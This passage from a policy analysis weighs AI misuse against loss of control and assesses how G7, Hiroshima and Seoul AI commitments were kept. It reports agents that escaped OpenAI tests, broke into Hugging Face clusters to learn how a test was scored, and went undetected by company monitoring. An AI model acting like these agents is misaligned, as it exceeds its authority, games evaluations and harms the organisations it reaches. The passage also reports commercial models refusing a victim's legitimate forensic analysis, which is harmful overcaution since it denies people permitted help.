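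In a case between rival states, five days would be long enough for suspicions of espionage to grow. A text that covered dangerous AI incidents of any cause would let officials start talking before they knew who was responsible. The October chair's statement comes closer to this than the joint declaration, because it covers loss of control as well as misuse and its request for information applies to incidents in general.

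Under the ministers' wording, a diplomat could still raise an accident with the other members, but would have to rely on goodwill because nothing in press accounts of the declaration would support the request.

### How the evidence on misuse compares

The ministers had good reason to worry about misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, a few of which succeeded. In February 2026 Amazon's security researchers described a Russian-speaking attacker, or small group, with limited skills who had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in less than six weeks. The attacker tended to move on when a target was well secured, which suggests that AI had increased the number of attacks more than their sophistication.

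That limit may not last. In its first statement on the break-in, OpenAI cited simulated-network tests by the UK AI Security Institute that show models such as GPT-5.6 Sol are increasingly able to carry out long, multi-step attacks.

Such tests are good evidence of what the models can do, but weak evidence of how often criminals will succeed in doing the same. An ordinary criminal with a ChatGPT account would first have to get past the safeguards, and the company might then notice and respond.

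OpenAI took the July break-in as a sign that these abilities carry over to real systems, and Hugging Face did have a working security team. The team detected the agents and shut them out, but only after they had reached several internal clusters. But the attack involved hundreds of agents working together for days, with far more computing power than most gangs could afford.

The number of known cases is weak evidence of which danger is greater, because criminals hide their attacks and AI companies have reasons to keep quiet about escapes from their own tests. The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in partly because the victim found it first. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) contrasted the break-in with earlier attacks, in which people used AI for individual tasks such as writing code or phishing emails. The Claude campaign of 2025 shows that the contrast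 was already less sharp.

The evidence does suggest that misuse has affected more organisations so far. The same level of skill is also probably more harmful when the person using it intends harm. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to find out how a test was scored, and left the public models alone. A gang with the same access could have demanded a ransom or put malicious code into models that thousands of companies download.

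But loss of control can come before malicious use. A developer runs agents on its newest model before anyone outside has access to it, sometimes with the safeguards off. Criminals usually have to wait for a release, a leak or an open-weight model that is nearly as good. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A government that prepares only for malicious actors could therefore miss the first serious incident with a new model, and the warning of what criminals might do with a similar one a few months later.

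Protection against one danger can also hinder the response to the other. Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders. The models' safeguards against misuse blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from somebody planning one. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers.

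## Whether earlier international promises on AI were kept

Neither Paris text is legally binding, so the best guide to their likely effect is how well governments and companies kept earlier voluntary promises on AI. G7 governments have a high score for compliance, but they earned it mostly on promises that were easy to keep. Many companies published the documents they had promised, but some later weakened the parts that could have cost them money.

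### How researchers in Toronto score the G7

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals based at the University of Toronto, has graded G7 promises every year since 1996. Its volunteers choose some of a summit's commitments and search public sources for what each member did about them. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. The group then turns the average into a percentage:

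percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

At their 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, G7 leaders promised to sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gave six of the eight members, counting the European Union, a score of +1, and gave the United States and Japan 0. The average is 0.75, which converts to a compliance score of 88 per cent.

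These percentages can be higher than the share of promises fully kept, because a government that only partly keeps every promise still scores 50 per cent. The G7's average for all subjects is 78 per cent, which its members could have reached by fully keeping 56 per cent of their promises and partly keeping the rest.

For AI the average is 92 per cent, according to Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*. He concludes that what G7 leaders promise together, their governments then do at home. But the figure rests on only four of the 57 AI commitments that the leaders made from 2018 to 2024:

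| Year | Promise | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Promote retraining for new kinds of jobs | 75% |
| 2019 | Continue to explore ways to share AI research and best practices | 100% |
| 2021 | Rally partners around the G7's approach to AI | 94% |
| 2023 | Have ministers set up the Hiroshima AI Process | 100% |

Governments could keep most of these four commitments by holding meetings, and none required a government to restrain an AI developer. The Kananaskis report adds two more AI commitments, on small firms and on energy supply chains, each with 88 per cent compliance. Including them lowers the average only to 91 per cent, but they concern using AI rather than making it safe. That focus was typical of Kananaskis, where Kirton found that only eight of 47 AI commitments recognised any risk, compared with 21 of 24 in 2018.

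The average score is lower across a wider set of commitments. In *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, Scott reports that G7 summits have made 332 commitments on digital technology, AI and quantum technology. The research group has assessed 22 of them, and Scott gives their average score as 74 per cent, slightly below the figure for all subjects. The high score for AI alone may therefore depend largely on which four promises the group happened to assess.

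### Would they have done it anyway?

A government can receive the top score for doing what it had already planned, and can count as having complied even if it fulfils a commitment by chance. The group's scoring rules, the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), call for deliberate new effort but also state that strict causality between promise and action "is not required".

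In the promise on small firms, the leaders said they would "sustain" investments, so a government that had already budgeted for such a programme in 2024 only had to leave it alone. Such a promise may still protect a programme when a finance minister is looking for cuts, but the score doesn't show whether any finance minister was looking for them.

The compliance reports don't compare the G7 with similar countries that made no promise, which would be a better test. If Australia, for example, supported its small firms just as generously over the same period, the summit probably made little difference.

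The method also works badly for secret cooperation, because a member gets −1 when scorers have exhausted their sources and found nothing. If Japan warned Canada about an escaped AI model and both kept the warning confidential, the volunteer scorers in Toronto would have to record that nothing had happened. The scorers may also favour commitments that members can fulfil within a year and for which reliable information exists. This keeps their work manageable but leaves out some of the harder promises.

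The scores are more useful for identifying governments that break their promises. The United States, for instance, scored −1 on the Kananaskis promise to explore all options for putting pressure on Russia, while most other members scored +1. The scores also show differences between members, from 95 per cent for the European Union to 65 per cent for Japan.

Under the manual, a promise to "continue to" do something counts as a commitment, and a minister's attendance at a later meeting can count as compliance. The foreign ministers' promise in Paris to continue discussing AI could therefore receive a perfect score if they all attend a later meeting.

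### What companies report under the Hiroshima AI Process

Companies send their voluntary reports under the Hiroshima AI Process to the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries. Nineteen organisations reported in the first round, in April 2025, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. By 2 October 2026, 31 had reported under a revised framework. Akinai points out that seven organisations were Japanese in each round, so all the growth came from other countries.

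More than 50 organisations pledged in May to use the new framework (OECD, 2026), but at least 20 still had not reported in October. The OECD first encouraged organisations to report by 1 September, in time for its next review. It has since given them until 15 January 2027 (OECD, *Inside AI risk management*).

The number of reports is also a poor measure of how much the process covers frontier AI. Those that pledged included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but also a preparatory school and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. Anthropic was not on the May list, although it had reported in 2025.

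#### The contents

In the first round of reporting, organisations answered 39 questions on topics such as how they look for risks, protect their systems and label AI-generated content. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues read the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed others. They found the reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages, hard to compare because some covered particular models and others covered the whole company.

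Most answers were also too general to verify. Companies wrote that they attack their own models to find weaknesses, but rarely gave figures such as error rates. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. A company might describe a procedure for stopping a dangerous test, for example, without saying whether anyone had ever used it.

The answers lacked detail partly because many questions covered only whether an organisation did something. Large developers also tended to link to documents they had already published. Bogen and colleagues noticed that companies under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail, although they had the staff to give more.

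The OECD tried to fix some of this in the 2026 version, which combines checkboxes with written explanations and asks directly about AI agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use agents, and that 20 of them have specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. This gap is worrying because the Hugging Face break-in depended on what the agents could reach.

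#### The checks

Nobody independently checks whether the reports are true. Under the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check only that an organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They "will not assess or verify the substance". The organisation itself attests that its answers are accurate.

The OECD can remove an organisation from its public list if the organisation gives false information or acts against its own report, but someone outside the OECD would have to discover the problem first. OpenAI submitted its report in 2025, but none of these checks would have revealed that its monitoring did not cover the tests from which its agents escaped a year later.

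Writing a report can still help a company, because someone has to ask each department how it handles incidents and may find that two departments each thought the other was responsible. Business customers can also use the reports to compare suppliers. These are decent results for a voluntary exercise, but reporting falls well short of inspection. Even among the 17 organisations that helped design the framework, fewer than half submitted a report in the first round.

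### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul

The promises made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 were more demanding. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that leading AI organisations agreed to them on 21 May. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Freshfields, the framework had to say how the company measures its models' risks, at what threshold a risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it, and how the company planned to stay below that threshold. If its safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or release the model. The details were due before the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

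Suppose a company decides that none of its models may guide an untrained person through making nerve gas. It tests a new model and finds that the model can do this. The company then trains the model to refuse such requests and asks outside experts to try to get past the refusals. If the experts keep succeeding, the company must not release the model, however much it has spent on it.

Twelve of the 20 companies published a framework of this kind, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies that had not done so as of late 2025.

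| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Twelve companies, or 60 per cent, kept the promise to publish a framework. That is a mediocre result for a promise that only required publishing a document, but the twelve include most of the companies that build the strongest models. Mistral's record is awkward for France. The company had not published its framework by late 2025, almost a year after the deadline, and in November 2026 it signed the Paris Declaration, which contains further promises about disclosure.

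Three of the six companies without a framework are Chinese. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, describes research by SemiAnalysis on nine Chinese developers, including two of those three, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI). Of the 857 models the nine companies released between 2021 and September 2026, only 31 had a published safety result, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results, and most of the nine had promised nothing in Seoul. Still, the Seoul commitments do not seem to have made publishing safety results normal in China.

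#### Quality and later weakening

The frameworks that did appear varied in how firmly they committed the company. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), from an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares the terms on notifying governments in two of them. Anthropic "will notify" a US government body if a model needs more than its ordinary level of protection. Google makes no firm promise, saying only that it "aims to share" information if a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses a serious risk that the company has not reduced.

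Companies also rewrote their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the decision. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them.

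The Seoul commitments made no exception for what competitors do. But the companies had always been free to set their own thresholds, so it is hard to say exactly when a revision breaks a commitment.

### From voluntary methods to law

Supporters of voluntary texts can accept most of this and still argue that the texts work, because they let companies and governments try out methods that legislators later make compulsory. For example, companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, twenty agreed to do so under the Seoul commitments, and in 2025 both the EU and California built rules around them.

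California's law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence because they know most about their own models, but gives public bodies the power to check. The law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

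The EU's code of practice falls between a promise and a law. Companies choose whether to sign it, but the AI Act binds them either way, and those that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way. The code also replaces vague promises, such as "aims to share", with procedures. According to the Future of Life Institute, a signatory must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, and explain what went wrong and why. It must then provide an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of solving the problem.

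This history probably made the laws easier to pass. A legislator in Sacramento could point to a dozen existing frameworks when a company objected that writing one was impossible. The laws also apply to companies that never kept the voluntary promise. If Mistral sells a sufficiently powerful model in Europe, it must give the European Commission a risk assessment, whether or not it produced the framework it promised in Seoul.

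But California might have passed a law without the Seoul commitments, so it's easy to give the voluntary texts too much credit. The G7 scores have the same problem of causation. Laws can also shape what companies do voluntarily. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, found that companies' Hiroshima reports emphasised EU legislation as a source of their approach. Some apparently voluntary good behaviour may therefore be preparation for a law.

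Laws based on the companies' method also have its weaknesses. In California, developers still write their own frameworks and can revise them, as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. The state then has to do the checking, and Ziosi thinks it still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

### When a promise becomes expensive

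Critics of voluntary promises expect companies to keep them only until a competitor makes doing so costly, and the OpenAI clause puts that in writing. A reasonable argument for the clause is that withholding a model does little for public safety if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

Anthropic, which had published the first of these frameworks, gave a similar reason for its revision in February. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead.

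OpenAI has since proposed combining collective action among laboratories with government measures that "shift incentives", in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. This suggests that the company does not think promises among competitors are enough. Yoshua Bengio made much the same point in May 2024, when he welcomed the Seoul commitments but said they would need formal regulation behind them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

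Access for outside testers has been unreliable too. Around the time of the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023, several companies agreed to let the British government's institute test models before release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had now declined twice in a month. Since June, American companies have also had to consider what Washington lets foreigners use, so competition may not have been the reason. OpenAI did not shut the institute out for good, and on 1 December the institute published tests of two of the company's newest models.

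Companies have also sometimes made real sacrifices by slowing down voluntarily. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organisations when it could presumably have sold it to everyone, and OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI acted after an embarrassing accident, and the Seoul thresholds were supposed to prompt action earlier than that.

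Governments also compete. The White House Accord is voluntary partly because the administration fears falling behind China, and a G7 member might hesitate to hold back its own companies if it expected other members not to hold back theirs.

### Which promises were kept

Governments and companies most often kept promises to set up a forum, publish a document or continue something they already wanted to do. All eight G7 members got full marks in 2025 for promoting investment in quantum technology and for improving border management, both of which most would have pursued without a summit.

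G7 members did worst, at 31 per cent, on a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals. No member got full marks, and France, Germany and Japan each got −1. The roadmap had to contain minimum criteria that all members accepted. This was harder than funding quantum laboratories, which each government can do alone, because countries with different mines, factories and suppliers had to agree on a common standard. The Paris Declaration's common framework for testing models is a similarly hard promise because it also requires members to agree.

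A deadline helped when each company could act alone. Several Seoul signatories published their frameworks just before the February 2025 summit in France, where not having one would have been embarrassing. xAI had only a draft by then and said the final version would follow within three months, but it took six months with no summit to prepare for.
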